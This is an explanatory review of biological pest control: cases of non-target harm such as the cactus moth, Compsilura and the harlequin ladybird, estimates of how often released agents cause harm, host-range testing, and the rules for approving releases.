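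*Reproductive Biology and Rearing Improvements of Apanteles opuntiarum* describes the moth's North American range as extending west to Texas and north to North Carolina. The first Texas record dates from July 2017. According to UT Austin, whose field laboratory tracks the invasion, the moth occupied 7.3 million acres of the state (about 30,000 square kilometres) by December 2024. It produces at least four generations a year there, more than anywhere else, and at its fastest it advanced about 30 miles a year. It also reached two Mexican islands in 2006 and 2007, but the government eradicated it from both. Mexico's prickly pear crop was worth over $200 million in 2022, and many wild prickly pear species also grow there.

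The invasive cactus moth's advance in Texas has slowed since 2022, when it began to reach thornscrub with dense prickly pear and more native cactus moths. Parasites that live on the native moths may also be attacking the invasive moth. If so, these shared parasites are protecting the cacti, an effect called apparent competition, but so far the evidence is mainly that native moths are more common where the invasion has slowed. UT Austin has helped develop a South American parasitic wasp to control the invasive moth, and its researchers expected to begin releasing the wasp in Texas in 2025.

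### A fly that needed other hosts

*Compsilura concinnata* is a European fly whose larvae eat caterpillars from the inside. In 1906, American entomologists began releasing it against two European pests, the gypsy moth (now also called the spongy moth) and the browntail moth. The gypsy moth has one generation a year and the fly has several, so the fly has to use other hosts for most of the year. Entomologists knew this and considered it an advantage, because a fly that could live on native caterpillars could spread ahead of the gypsy moth. They kept releasing it until 1986.

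In 1915 the US Department of Agriculture began a 15-year survey of the native insects that such parasites attacked. Its staff collected more than 300,000 caterpillars and reared them to see what emerged. The fly had attacked 67 percent of the 164 well-sampled species of larger moths and butterflies. It had attacked 92 percent of the 59 species for which staff had collected more than 200 caterpillars over more than nine years, so much of the apparent limit to its host range was due to limited sampling.

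The fly's hosts included giant silk moths, some of which declined sharply in the northeastern United States in the 1950s. George Boettner and colleagues later placed laboratory-reared caterpillars outdoors in Massachusetts, then collected them to see how many the fly had killed. According to Louda and colleagues, it killed 81 percent of cecropia moth caterpillars and 67.5 percent of promethea moth caterpillars. The fly also emerged from 36 percent of the wild buck moth caterpillars that Boettner's team collected. The real losses may be higher, because the team did not include the oldest caterpillars.

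These death rates are very high, but they do not prove that the fly caused the decline. Some of the caterpillars might have died of something else anyway. Habitat loss, the regrowth of forest on open land and spraying against the gypsy moth could also have contributed. Nobody has fully explained how all three species survived about 95 years of attack, though places that the fly seldom reaches may have helped. The fly probably did serious harm to at least some of the silk moths, but nobody can say how much of their decline it caused.

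It did not clearly control the gypsy moth, which remained a serious pest, but Joseph Elkinton and Boettner credit it with helping to drive the browntail moth out of much of its North American range.

In Fiji, a parasitic fly may have driven its target extinct. Entomologists brought *Bessa remota* from Malaya in 1925 to control the Levuana moth, which was stripping the islands' coconut palms. The release saved the coconut crop, and the moth soon became rare. It is now widely listed as extinct, which is plausible because the fly could live on other hosts as the moth declined. But the biologist Armand Kuris has argued that the moth may not have been native to Fiji and may survive elsewhere.

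### The harlequin ladybird

The harlequin ladybird (*Harmonia axyridis*) comes from Asia and eats large numbers of aphids. Companies have bred and sold it for augmentative control, which does not rely on released insects establishing permanently, but it established anyway. It was first released in the United States in 1916 but did not form a lasting wild population there until 1988. Ladybirds from eastern North America then helped to found populations in Europe, South America and Africa.

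Camacho-Cervantes, Ortega-Iturriaga and del-Val (2017), in *From effective biocontrol agent to successful invader*, combined published records with a survey of entomologists and found the species in 59 countries outside its native range. One expert told them that Switzerland did not permit its use, but that it was now the most abundant ladybird there. Another respondent said that Brazilian companies were still selling it.

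The harlequin ladybird can harm native ladybirds by eating their larvae and competing with them for aphids. It also carries a microscopic parasite that is harmless to it but kills other ladybird species. The survey is weak evidence that predation, competition and the parasite have caused declines, because only 74 of the 473 entomologists replied, and 19 of those mentioned a threat to native ladybirds or other arthropods.

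Counts and distribution records are more convincing. In 2012, Helen Roy and colleagues analysed long-term records and found that seven of eight native ladybird species in Britain and five of eight in Belgium had declined substantially after the harlequin arrived. The two-spot ladybird declined most, by 44 percent in Britain and 30 percent in Belgium within five years. Peter Brown and Roy followed ladybirds at sites in eastern England until 2016 and also attributed native declines to the harlequin. Their results show that the harm lasted beyond the first few years, but not whether it has continued over the past decade.

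Some ecologists suspect that native ladybirds have often moved away rather than died out. The best evidence comes from Utah, where Edward Evans studied another introduced species, the seven-spot ladybird, in alfalfa fields. After it arrived, the fields lost many of their aphids and almost all of their native ladybirds. When Evans raised aphid numbers to their earlier level, the native ladybirds came back. They had apparently been living in wilder habitats and visiting the fields only when food was plentiful.

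In the American Midwest, native ladybirds may similarly have become scarce in crops because the harlequin controls the aphids there, while remaining fairly common outside farmland. If so, surveys confined to crops would overstate the loss of native species. But this cannot explain every decline. In the northeastern United States, entomologists found the once-common nine-spotted ladybird only five times between 1985 and the early 2000s, despite extensive searches, after the seven-spot had spread there. The timing suggests but does not prove that the seven-spot contributed to the decline.

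The harlequin has also been a nuisance to people, sheltering in houses over winter and sometimes tainting wine when it is harvested with the grapes. Whether these harms outweigh its value in controlling aphids probably depends on the place, but anyone who sells it in a country it has not reached is also making that decision for neighbouring countries.

### Gall flies that fed mice

In the 1970s, entomologists released two species of *Urophora* gall fly in North America to control spotted knapweed, a European weed of western grasslands. The flies lay their eggs in the flower heads, and the plant forms hard galls around the larvae. The galls reduce seed production, but knapweed produces so many seeds that it continued to spread. The flies attacked no native plants, so they were safe by the usual standard. They also became extremely abundant because knapweed was so plentiful.

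The larvae spend the winter in the dead seed heads, and deer mice climb up to eat them. Dean Pearson and colleagues examined the stomachs of mice from knapweed-infested land in Montana and found that the larvae made up more than four-fifths of the diet in winter, when mice normally run short of food.

Pearson and Callaway then looked for effects on other species. Deer mice carry Sin Nombre virus, a hantavirus that can kill people. Mice with antibodies to the virus, a sign of infection, were over three times as abundant where the flies provided food. The study did not measure human illness, and nobody has shown that the flies caused any human cases.

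The mice also eat the seeds of native plants but tend to avoid knapweed seeds. In a field experiment, Pearson and Callaway used herbicide to suppress knapweed on some plots, which took away the flies' food and so the mice's winter supply of flies. The treated plots had fewer mice, which ate fewer seeds and did less to prevent arrowleaf balsamroot, a large native wildflower, from establishing. The herbicide removed knapweed and its flies together, so the experiment cannot fully separate their effects. But the mice's stomach contents make the flies a likely cause, and the damage to seedlings matched the changes in mouse numbers.

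Like the risky control agent in the earlier model, the flies stay numerous because the pest does, but they do their harm as prey. People have since released other insects against the weed, including root-feeding weevils, and Ensing, Bourchier and colleagues (2020) reported in *Classical biological control leads to long term declines* that spotted knapweed had declined under biological control. Where the weed declines, the mice should lose their extra food.

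### Are specialists safer?

Some ecologists now question the usual lesson from such cases, which is to release only specialists. They accept that a strict specialist cannot attack other species, but they think near-specialists may be the most dangerous agents. A near-specialist can multiply on the pest and then concentrate its attacks on the few native relatives it can also eat. A very broad generalist divides its attacks among so many species that none may suffer much. On this view, a moderate generalist such as a ladybird could be the best choice, because it can survive on other prey and then gather wherever the pest breaks out.

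They base the argument on nine well-studied insects. *Rhinocyllus* fits it, and so does a pair of related wasps that attack the cabbage white butterfly in North America. One, *Cotesia rubecula*, feeds almost entirely on that pest and seems to do little harm. The other, *C. glomerata*, has a slightly wider diet and attacks a native butterfly whose range has shrunk. The Chinese mantis, at the other extreme, eats a huge variety of insects. Researchers compared large field plots with and without it and found many weak effects on other species but no strong ones.

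Those who make the argument acknowledge that nine insects are too few to settle the matter. The fly *Compsilura* is evidence against the argument because it attacks more than 200 species and still kills most of the caterpillars of some silk moths. Several of the generalists, including the mantis, arrived by accident, so they do not represent the species anyone would choose to release. The mantis also hardly increased plant growth, so farmers would have gained little from it.

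The nine also do not include the wolfsnail or the mongoose. A predator's wide diet protects native species only if it eats little of each, and the wolfsnail ate a lot of *Partula*.

Those who favour specialists can point to the record of weed control. Suckling and Sforza found that only four of 512 species released against weeds were known to have reduced populations of non-target plants. All of the affected plants were thistles or cacti, and Suckling and Sforza consider the harm predictable. Their paper predates the recent argument for generalists and covers only recorded harm, but it suggests that near-specialists seldom cause damage as severe as *Rhinocyllus* did.

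New Zealand allows a more direct comparison of two related parasitic wasps, both released against weevils that damage pasture and forage crops. *Microctonus aethiopoides* was released in 1982 after minimal testing. Before releasing *M. hyperodae* in 1991, researchers tested it on 24 weevil species and found a much narrower host range. In the field, *M. aethiopoides* attacked 16 of the 48 weevil species examined and parasitized an average of 23 percent of the individuals in the non-target species it attacked, while *M. hyperodae* attacked three species and parasitized 2 percent. *M. aethiopoides* also attacked *Rhinocyllus*, a weevil that New Zealand had imported to control thistles. The specialist, *M. hyperodae*, was plainly safer in this case, but the Argentine stem weevil later evolved resistance to it.

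Much of the disagreement is over what counts as a specialist. *Cactoblastis* eats little besides prickly pears, which is a narrow diet in Australia but a very broad one in Mexico. *Rhinocyllus* specialized on thistles, but North America has more than 90 native thistle species. The number of plant species a control agent can eat matters less than how many of them are native to the places it can reach. By that measure, neither insect was a specialist in North America.

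Pearson and Callaway want agents to be effective as well as narrow in their diet. This is better advice than relaxing the rule, but an effective specialist can still cause problems. In the western United States, the leaf beetle *Diorhabda elongata* defoliates tamarisk, an invasive tree that had replaced native trees along many rivers. Researchers have found little evidence that the beetle harms other plants. But endangered birds had begun nesting in the tamarisk, and the beetle can remove it faster than native trees grow back. The US Department of Agriculture suspended its use of the beetle in 2010, but by then the beetle was spreading by itself.

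## How often released control agents cause harm

The wolfsnail, the cane toad and the thistle weevil are famous for the harm they caused, so they are poor evidence of how often releases cause harm. Reviewers' estimates range from well under 1 percent to 22 percent. Most of the difference comes from what they counted as harm and which releases they included.

### The counts

The most thorough count covers species released against weeds. In *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?*, Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer (2019) found records of 60 species attacking non-target plants, or 13.1 percent of the 457 species in a world catalogue of deliberate releases up to 2008. The count includes attacks on native plants, crops and garden ornamentals, but excludes feeding seen only in laboratory or field trials and attacks confined to other invasive weeds closely related to the target.

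The share of species that attacked non-target plants fell from 18.2 percent of those first released by 1960 to 9.9 percent of those first released between 1991 and 2008. This decline just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and people have had less time to notice attacks by the newer species. The same species was often released in several countries or against several weeds, and the trend is clearer when each release is counted separately. Of 1,517 releases, 8 percent led to non-target attack, and the share fell from 14.8 to 5.3 percent over the same periods.

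Suckling and Sforza rated how severe the attacks were on a five-step scale, which they adapted from one that New Zealand's regulators use for new organisms. Their figure of four harmful species out of 512 (0.8 percent) depends on that scale.

| Step | Effect on individual plants | Effect on the plant population |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Occasional feeding; the control agent rarely develops on the plant | None |
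| Minor | Feeding damage | Seasonal feeding on fewer than half the plants, which recover |
| Moderate | Plants survive or reproduce less well | The control agent maintains itself on the plant and affects reproduction across the population |
| Major | Some plants die and others reproduce less | A readily detectable effect |
| Massive | Plants die before reproducing | Rapid decline or loss of the species |

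The upper steps of the scale also cover damage to habitats and ecosystems. Suckling and Sforza call an effect significant only if it is moderate or worse, because the plant population starts to suffer at that level. They found records of non-target effects for 43 of the 512 species. The worst effect was minimal for 33 of them, minor for six, and moderate or worse for the other four. They could not rate 53 of the 193 cases in their database because those cases lacked enough information.

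Insects released against other insects have also attacked non-target species more often than they have been found to harm native ones. Hajek and colleagues cite two older surveys, which found that 16 percent of 313 parasitic insects introduced to North America and 22 percent of 243 control agents in Hawaii had attacked non-target hosts. They also cite a world review that found only eight cases of measured harm to native species, less than 0.4 percent of the more than 2,000 species introduced against insects and other arthropods.

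Gutierrez and colleagues cite a similar figure of ten harmful cases among more than 2,000 natural enemies. That list covers control agents for both insects and weeds, and it includes the mongoose, the cane toad, the wolfsnail and mosquitofish. It is limited to well-documented effects on populations of native species. It omits the cactus moth in Florida because nobody deliberately released the moth there, and the harlequin ladybird in Europe because companies sold it for augmentative control. Although the two rates are close, only one of the eight insects that Hajek and colleagues report, the fly *Compsilura*, is also among the ten.

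In the newest count, *Benefits and Risks of Native and Exotic Biological Control Agents*, van Lenteren and Bueno (2026) examined 1,099 natural enemies that people had tested or used in Latin America and the Caribbean. They found reports of harm for three introduced species: the harlequin ladybird, the cane toad and the mongoose. That is 0.3 percent of the total, but this figure understates the risk from introduced species because most of the 1,099 were native and very unlikely to become invaders. About 454 were foreign, and only about 200 of those are known to have established. Among these established species, which had a chance to do lasting harm, the share is about 1.5 percent. The only two introduced vertebrates, the cane toad and the mongoose, both did harm.

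Their evidence came mainly from book chapters by researchers in each country, not from original data. Until about 50 years ago, people did not usually monitor side effects. The chapters mention no harm from any introduced parasitic insect, but Hajek and colleagues, including van Lenteren, list two parasitic wasps that may have displaced other parasitic insects in Brazil.

### Why 13 percent and under 1 percent are compatible

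The 13 percent is the share of control agents that fed on a species they were not meant to eat, while the figures below 1 percent are for those that reduced such a species' numbers. Most attacks never go that far. Hinz and colleagues sorted the attacks into three kinds:

- **Collateral damage** happens when insects have destroyed the target and briefly feed on unrelated plants nearby. They cannot develop there, so it ends within days or a couple of weeks. It made up 14 percent of cases.
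- **Spillover** affects relatives of the target near large populations of the control agent. The insects may develop on these plants but cannot maintain a population without the weed. It made up 44 percent.
- **Sustained attack** can continue whether or not the target is present, because the insects can live on the non-target plant alone. It made up 33 percent.

The remaining cases were unclear. Apparent competition depends on spillover, in which the weed supplies the insects that attack other plants. Hinz and colleagues know of no case in which spillover reduced a nontarget plant population, though few studies have checked. One of those studies followed a weevil that Canada released in 1997 against houndstongue. The weevil also attacked a native relative of houndstongue, but over three years the attacks did not persist where houndstongue was absent. In a population model, the weevil prevented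 only houndstongue from replacing itself.

Of the 60 species that attacked non-target plants, 42 attacked native plants and 18 sustained their attacks. Hinz and colleagues think only two of the 18, the thistle weevils *Rhinocyllus* and *Larinus*, could reduce a native plant's population. Those two are 0.4 percent of all 457 species. Suckling and Sforza's four also include the cactus moth and a third thistle weevil, whose moderate rating they say may be too high.

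### What the low figures leave out

Counting control agents that died out after release makes the rate of harm look lower than it is among those that established. Suckling and Sforza cite an establishment rate of 61 percent for weed control agents. If that holds for their 512 species, about 312 established, and the four harmful ones make up 1.3 percent of those. Data from Hinz and colleagues allow a similar correction. Of the roughly 650 releases for which they knew how abundant the control agent had become, about 13 percent led to non-target attack, compared with 8 percent of all releases.

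They also found that attack was about as common where the control agent had become abundant as where it had stayed scarcer. But an attack is recorded even if only a few insects are feeding, so the result has little bearing on how much damage the attacks did. It is therefore weak evidence against the model of apparent competition, in which abundance drives the harm.

Suckling and Sforza's 0.8 percent also excludes indirect harm, which they assessed separately. They found four cases of moderate or greater effect, but regard two, the knapweed gall flies and the tamarisk beetle, as unproven. In the other two, other weeds got worse after a beetle cleared St John's wort, and *Rhinocyllus* reduced the native flies that live on thistle seeds. Counting every control agent involved in the four cases would raise the number of harmful species from four to eight, or about 2.6 percent of those that established.

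Insects released against other insects can do harm without attacking non-target species, so the share that attack such species is not an upper limit on the share that do harm. *Non-target effects of insect biocontrol agents and trends in host specificity* (van Driesche and Hoddle, 2016) lists five types of effect on other species. An introduced insect can attack native insects, compete with native species for prey, interbreed with them, or attack the insects that people have released against weeds. The fifth type of effect is beneficial. In three of the eight measured cases that Hajek and colleagues report, the only mechanism they list is competition with native parasitic insects.

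These corrections raise the rate for weed control agents to between 1 and 3 percent, which is still low. It is harder to estimate how much harm has gone unnoticed.

### The dispute over safety

Until the early 1980s, most entomologists considered biological control very safe, mainly because it avoided insecticides. Howarth (1983), in *Classical biocontrol: panacea or Pandora's box*, challenged that view by describing harm to non-target species in Hawaii, where people had indiscriminately introduced a great many animals in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. He returned to the subject in an influential 1991 review. Other entomologists strongly criticized how he had interpreted the data. In a Hawaiian survey published in 1988, more than a fifth of the control agents had attacked non-target species, which supported Howarth, but all of those agents had arrived before 1967, which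 supported his critics.

In *How Risky Is Biological-Control*, the ecologists Simberloff and Stiling (1996) accept that there are few documented cases of harm relative to the number of releases. They argue that this is not evidence of safety, because there is so little monitoring of non-target species, especially far from release sites. They write that discovering such harm usually depends on "a remarkable concatenation of events". Introduced species can also spread and evolve, which makes their effects harder to predict, and Simberloff and Stiling consider regulation too weak, particularly for agents released against insects. In a second paper that year, *Risks of Species Introduced for Biological-Control*, they suggest that the known problems might be only a small part of the total.

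The best-documented cases of harm are well documented partly because of luck. Louda was already tracking Platte thistles when the weevil reached the prairie she was studying, and Clarke and Murray had studied Moorea's tree snails for years before the wolfsnail arrived. If they had been working on other species, both declines would have been much harder to reconstruct.

Defenders replied in several ways. *Biocontrol* (1998) describes the critics as reluctant to propose workable solutions. Hinz and colleagues point out that biological control has come under particular scrutiny, even though herbicides and mechanical weeding also damage native species. Suckling and Sforza acknowledge that most programmes lack follow-up studies, but think people would probably have noticed a falling plant population. Hajek and colleagues expect closer study to reveal more harm from both control agents and the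 pests, so they want any assessment to compare the two.

The claim that people would have noticed harm is fairly convincing for conspicuous plants in well-studied countries. More than twenty years after Simberloff and Stiling's warning, Hinz and colleagues found only a few weed control agents that threatened native plant populations, which is some evidence against there being many undetected cases. The claim is much less convincing for insects. Most native insects have no population records from before a release, and even the 15-year American survey missed many of *Compsilura*'s hosts. For control agents released against insects, the figure of less than 0.4 percent is best read as a minimum.

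Simberloff and Stiling were right that a short list of recorded harm does not prove safety, but it doesn't prove hidden harm either, and refusing a release has drawbacks too. Hajek and colleagues attribute the fall in introductions since the 1980s largely to concerns about such harm. In *Biocontrol in Hawaii* (2008), Holland, Christensen and colleagues observed that disagreement there over ecological damage and agricultural benefit had increased in recent decades.

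### A few predators did most of the damage

Even when few control agents cause harm, the total harm can be large. A few predators with broad diets account for most of the extinctions that researchers attribute to control agents. The wolfsnail accounts for the most, including 30 tree snail species in the Society Islands alone, and the mongoose probably accounts for three more species. Among insects, the nearest equivalent is the fly that Fiji imported to control its coconut moth. The fly may also have eliminated a native moth, *Heteropan dolens*, but nobody has done the survey needed to confirm this.

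Hajek and colleagues generally defend biological control, but they call the effects of the wolfsnail and the cane toad "catastrophic". They know of no insect or other arthropod predator with a measured effect on close relatives of its target prey. This includes the harlequin and seven-spot ladybirds, which mainly displaced other ladybirds rather than relatives of their target prey.

An average would hide this difference. If 999 control agents harmed nothing and one wiped out 30 species, the average would be 0.03 extinctions per agent. That figure would overstate the danger of a specialized wasp and greatly understate the danger of a predatory snail.

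Counting species also leaves out how many times each one was released. The wolfsnail and the mongoose count as one species each, but people introduced each of them to dozens of places, and every introduction could have caused damage.

### How often biological control works

Most releases do no recorded harm, but most also fail to control the pest. Mills puts the failure rate at 62 percent for species used against weeds (277 of 449) and 74 percent for those used against insects and other arthropods (1,764 of 2,384).

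The 74 percent failure rate is probably too low. It appears to come from subtracting 620 successes from 2,384 species. But 620 is the number of successful introductions in BIOCAT, a database of insects introduced against insect pests, and some species succeeded in several countries. BIOCAT lists 6,158 introductions up to 2010. About a third of them established, but only 10 percent controlled the pest satisfactorily, a failure rate of 90 percent. The rate is lower when counted by pest species. Introductions satisfactorily controlled 172 of 588 pest species in at least one place, a failure rate of 71 percent.

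Hajek and colleagues report that success rates have improved since the 1950s, while Mills sees little evidence of a significant improvement over time. Both can be right, because the rates declined between the 1910s and the 1950s, and the later gains partly offset that decline.

Claims that biocontrol agents succeed need as much scrutiny as claims that they are safe. In the book that van Lenteren and Bueno used, 88 percent of the established foreign parasitic insects reduced a pest. BIOCAT lists only 45 percent of the established species in the same region as having done so. Most of the book's chapters gave no quantitative data, and the 88 percent includes cases of partial control.

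Gutierrez and colleagues cite a comparison with a similar problem. In it, biological control has partly or completely controlled 226 insect pests and 57 weeds and caused harm in ten cases. An insect pest counted as a success if control partly worked in a single country, whereas harm counted only if there was good evidence of an effect on a native population. The balance is probably still favourable, but the true ratio of successes to harms is likely to be lower than 28 to 1.

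Suckling and Sforza's scale allows a fairer comparison because it can also measure benefits. In New Zealand, 24 percent of weed control agents brought moderate to massive benefits, including two whose benefits were massive. In the United States, the major weed programmes of the twentieth century were worth more than $180 million a year after research costs, mainly because landowners needed less herbicide.

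### The cassava mealybug

The cassava mealybug programme shows how large the benefits can be. Cassava is a staple across much of sub-Saharan Africa. In the early 1970s, the mealybug and a plant-eating mite arrived from the American tropics on cuttings meant for plant breeding. They spread quickly and destroyed so much of the crop that more than 200 million people faced severe food insecurity. Native ladybirds ate the mealybug but hardly reduced its numbers.

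Entomologists searched for the cassava mealybug's natural enemies in Central and South America, where cassava comes from, and first released the parasitic wasp *Anagyrus lopezi* in Benin. The wasp established widely and has kept the mealybug scarce across Africa. It did the same in Asia after the pest spread there.

Gutierrez and colleagues, who did much of the research on the programme, simulated its effect on yields using weather records from 1981 to 1990. In the model, the uncontrolled mealybug reduced an average plant's root yield by 1,085 grams of dry weight, nearly a third of what the plant would otherwise have produced. After the release, simulated yields recovered to about 95 percent of their earlier level. The wasp contributed more than twice as much to this recovery as a fungal disease that also kills mealybugs, and field observations support the wasp's larger role.

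The campaign against the cassava mite succeeded even though most of the species released failed. Entomologists released more than 11.3 million predatory mites of 11 species in 20 countries. Eight species never established and a ninth did not spread widely. The other two halved the pest's numbers and raised cassava yields by a third.

The wasp *A. lopezi* is on neither list of harmful control agents. There is no common unit for comparing the food supply of 200 million people with the loss of 30 snail species, but releasing the wasp and releasing the wolfsnail were separate decisions about very different animals. Refusing to release the snail would not have reduced Africa's cassava harvest.

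### Choosing the right comparison

The risk of a proposed release should be estimated from earlier releases of the same kind. For a weed-control insect that has undergone modern testing, the best starting point is the 9.9 percent rate of non-target attack since 1991. The chance of population-level harm is much smaller. Risk also depends on location. Among releases that led to non-target attack, 87 percent in North America affected native plants, compared with 48 percent in Australia. North America has more native plants closely related to the target weeds, so the estimate should be higher for an insect released there against a thistle.

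Older surveys suggest that 16 to 22 percent of parasitic insects released against other insects also attack species other than their target. Van Driesche and Hoddle found that the species released since 1985 have become more specialized, so the rate may now be lower. Insect predators with broad diets are probably riskier. In Latin America and the Caribbean, one of the 55 foreign invertebrate predators that established was reported to cause harm, compared with none of about 145 parasitic insects. The difference is only one species, but it is consistent with the predators' broader diets.

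None of these rates fits augmentative releases, where the first step is to estimate whether the insects could survive outdoors. BIOCAT lists no harmful introductions in Latin America because it covers only classical control and so omits the harlequin ladybird. A few of the species sold for augmentative release have become pests, but nobody has calculated a reliable rate.

There is no reliable rate for predatory snails and vertebrates either, but their record is very poor. The low figures for insects do not justify releasing a predatory snail or a vertebrate, nor does a good regional record that includes no comparable animals. For example, *The risk of classical biological control in Florida* (Frank and McCoy, 2007) lists 60 invertebrates, 59 of them insects, that people had imported and established in the state by 2003, but no vertebrates.

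## Testing before release and removal afterwards

Host-range testing is the main safeguard against another case like the thistle weevil. Before anyone releases a candidate control agent, researchers offer it a series of other species to see which it attacks. The testing works well for insects that eat weeds, but less well for predators. When testing fails, people can try to remove the control agent or protect the species it harms, and either can take decades.

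### How host-range testing works

Testing starts in libraries and museums, where researchers collect every record of what the candidate eats and of species that live alongside it unharmed (Van Driesche and Hoddle, 1997, *Should arthropod parasitoids and predators be subject to host range testing*). These records contain mistakes, because people sometimes misidentify the insect or its food. They are also sparse for predators, because people seldom see a predator make a kill, whereas anyone rearing a parasitic insect can see it emerge from its host.

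Researchers then choose which species to test. They can't test every plant in a country, so for weed-control insects they start with the target's closest relatives and work outward to other genera and families. This makes sense because related plants tend to have similar chemical defences. Mustard oils, for example, occur throughout the cabbage family, and the insects that specialise on that family tolerate them or even use them to find food. If an insect refuses several members of a family, researchers assume it will refuse the rest. They also test crops and rare native species that are only distantly related to the target.

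In a no-choice test, researchers shut the insect in with only one test plant and see whether the larvae develop and the adults lay eggs. A starving insect may accept food it would ignore outdoors, so the test tends to exaggerate the host range, but a refusal is strong evidence that the plant is safe. Coquillett's cages of vedalia larvae in 1889 were a crude version of this test.

In a choice test, the insect gets the test plant and the target together. This shows which one it prefers and is closer to real conditions where the two grow side by side, but the result can be badly misleading where they don't. *Rhinocyllus* generally preferred musk thistle, but that preference did not protect the Platte thistles on a prairie that had no musk thistle. Researchers sometimes add a field test, in which they set plants out in the open and the insect is free to leave.

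In many laboratory tests, the insect neither clearly accepts nor clearly refuses a plant. To find a way to interpret such results, Quentin Paynter, who works on weed control in New Zealand, and his colleagues compared laboratory results with what insects did after release. They scored each test plant by how well the insect performed on it relative to the target weed. In the field, insects almost never attacked plants that scored below a certain threshold and almost always attacked those above it.

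### How well the tests predict

Hinz and colleagues found that people could have foreseen about half of the known attacks by weed-control agents on non-target plants from the information available before release. Better tests would not have prevented those attacks, because the problem was the decision to release the agents. The people who released *Rhinocyllus*, for instance, expected it to attack some native thistles and went ahead.

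Of the attacks that nobody predicted, 93.5 percent were on plants that nobody had tested. Only four were on plants that researchers had tested and wrongly cleared. These figures imply about 62 unpredicted attacks, 58 of them on untested plants. Hinz and colleagues sometimes had to assume that a plant was untested when the records were unclear, so the tests may have been slightly less reliable than the figures suggest. But even if a few of the 58 attacks were on plants that had been tested and wrongly cleared, the main weakness was the choice of which plants to test.

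Until 1960, researchers either did no testing or mainly checked that the insect would spare crops. Over the next thirty years they tested more relatives of the target weed, but usually ones from the weed's home region, which is why *Rhinocyllus* was tested on so many European thistles and so few American ones. From about 1990 they increasingly included native plants from the place of release, and genetic studies helped them identify the weed's close relatives. Among the species first released between 1991 and 2008, Hinz and colleagues found only two that sustained an attack on a non-target plant.

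Testing is harder when the target is an insect, because keeping colonies of test insects takes much more work than keeping potted plants, so fewer species can be tested. According to Van Driesche and Hoddle, researchers traditionally did not check whether a candidate would attack native insects, only whether it could develop on the pest and whether it would attack the pest's other parasites or insects already used to control weeds.

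Relatedness is also a poorer guide to what these control agents eat. Some parasitic wasps attack up to 40 species of leaf-mining moth from several families, as long as the caterpillars are on the right kind of plant and on the underside of the leaf. Most predators are even less selective, and what they eat depends largely on size, taste and habitat. The giant African snail and *Partula* belong to different families, so a list ordered by relatedness to the pest would have reached *Partula* late, if at all, while a list of small snails within the wolfsnail's reach would have put *Partula* first.

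Van Driesche and Hoddle recommended a modest expansion of testing for insects released on continents and a much larger one for islands. That was a sensible priority because the worst losses have happened on islands.

### What the tests miss

Laboratory tests mostly measure which species a control agent can physically feed on or develop in. Whether it will do so outdoors also depends on whether the agent and the other species live in the same places at the same time. Messing and Wright point out that quarantine space is expensive and artificial, which limits how much of this researchers can study there.

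Kaufman and Wright tested a method that estimates a biocontrol agent's effect on a native species by multiplying probabilities. As an invented example, suppose a wasp occupies 30 percent of a native moth's habitat, is active all year, and kills 20 percent of the caterpillars where the two overlap. It would then kill 6 percent of the caterpillars overall. A cage test alone would show only that the wasp can attack the moth.

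They applied this method to three foreign wasps that already attack *Udea stellata*, a native Hawaiian moth, using only data from outside Hawaii, and compared the predictions with moth deaths in the field. Entomologists had brought two of the wasps from Texas in 1942 to control a sugarcane pest. The published records of those two came from farmland and grassland, while the moth lives in forest and scrub. Their predicted overlap with the moth therefore ranged from none to complete, which was too wide to be of much use to a regulator. The method's predictions were reasonable when there was plenty of data from the wasp's home range and poor when there was little. Adding ecological information improved them.

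*Risk analysis frameworks used in biological control* (Meurisse, Marcot and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that traces risk from the control agent's spread, through its contact with other species, to harm to populations of those species.

A second gap is that researchers test agents on species from the country considering the release, but insects cross borders. Of the 457 weed-control agents that Hinz and colleagues studied, 67 later reached other countries on their own or by accident, and 14 of those attacked non-target plants there. Six of the 14 had no recorded attacks in the country that originally released them. Such spread is fairly common, though the cactus moth's arrival in Florida was unusually damaging.

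Host-range tests also can't detect indirect effects. No feeding test would have shown that the knapweed gall flies would become food for mice. Van Driesche and Hoddle describe a longer chain of effects in Britain, where a virus killed most of the rabbits. With less grazing, the vegetation grew taller. This may have contributed to the decline of a rare blue butterfly, which depended on a species of ant that was sensitive to vegetation height.

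Scientists disagree about how much to worry that biocontrol agents will evolve to attack new hosts. In Undark's *Is It Time for a New Era in Invasive Species Control?* (2025), Kayri Havens of the Chicago Botanic Garden warns that a starving insect population may evolve to eat a slightly different plant. George Heimpel, who studies biological control at the University of Minnesota, replies that specialised agents may shift towards a close relative of their host, but that he knows of no case in which one switched to an entirely new kind of host. Wright and Au (2026), in *Resident Parasitoids and Biotic Resistance to Invasive Species in Hawaiʻi*, also note that specialised parasitic insects do not readily evolve to use new hosts.

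Heimpel is probably right about large jumps in diet, but the native species at risk may be a close relative of the target. Evolution can also change traits other than diet, as it did with the speed of Australia's cane toads.

### Rules for approving a release

In 1996 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) published a code of conduct for importing and releasing foreign control agents. It became international plant health standard number 3 (ISPM 3), and governments revised it in 2005. Under the code, an importer should tell the government, before the organism arrives, what it is, what it eats and what harm it might do. The government then decides on quarantine and release, and the effects should be monitored afterwards. Each country decides how much risk to accept.

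New Zealand's Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act, also from 1996, sets a firmer limit. The regulator must refuse any organism likely to significantly displace a native species within its natural habitat, however useful the organism might be. If the organism passes that test, the regulator weighs its benefits against its risks. Australia's formal risk analysis is narrower. It considers only effects on species other than the target, according to the Department of Agriculture's *Biological control agents*.

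In the United States, the Department of Agriculture's plant health agency reviews the test results and an environmental assessment. It consults outside scientists, other agencies, Native American communities and the public before deciding whether and where to allow a release. Undark reports that testing and permitting take three to 15 years and cost $1 million to $2 million. Mark Wright, the Hawaiian entomologist who worked with Messing and Kaufman, supports careful review but calls this one "a long, convoluted, crazy process".

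### What refusal costs

In 2003 Messing and Wright tried to introduce an African wasp that attacks the Mediterranean fruit fly, one of the world's most damaging fruit pests. In quarantine they offered it Hawaii's other pest fruit flies, a fly that helps to control a weed, and a native rainforest fly. It did not successfully attack any of them. It is hard to think of a better result from such tests, although a handful of test species cannot rule out every risk. As of their 2006 article, after more than two years of research, they still had no permit from Hawaii, so they had reason to be frustrated and were hardly neutral.

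A foreign gall wasp reached Hawaii in 2005, laid its eggs in the new growth of the native wiliwili tree and killed many of the trees. People began storing seeds in case the species disappeared. In 2008 the state released a second wasp, from Africa, whose young eat the gall wasp's larvae, and the wiliwili survived. Wright thinks the species might be extinct by now if the state had refused to release the second wasp.

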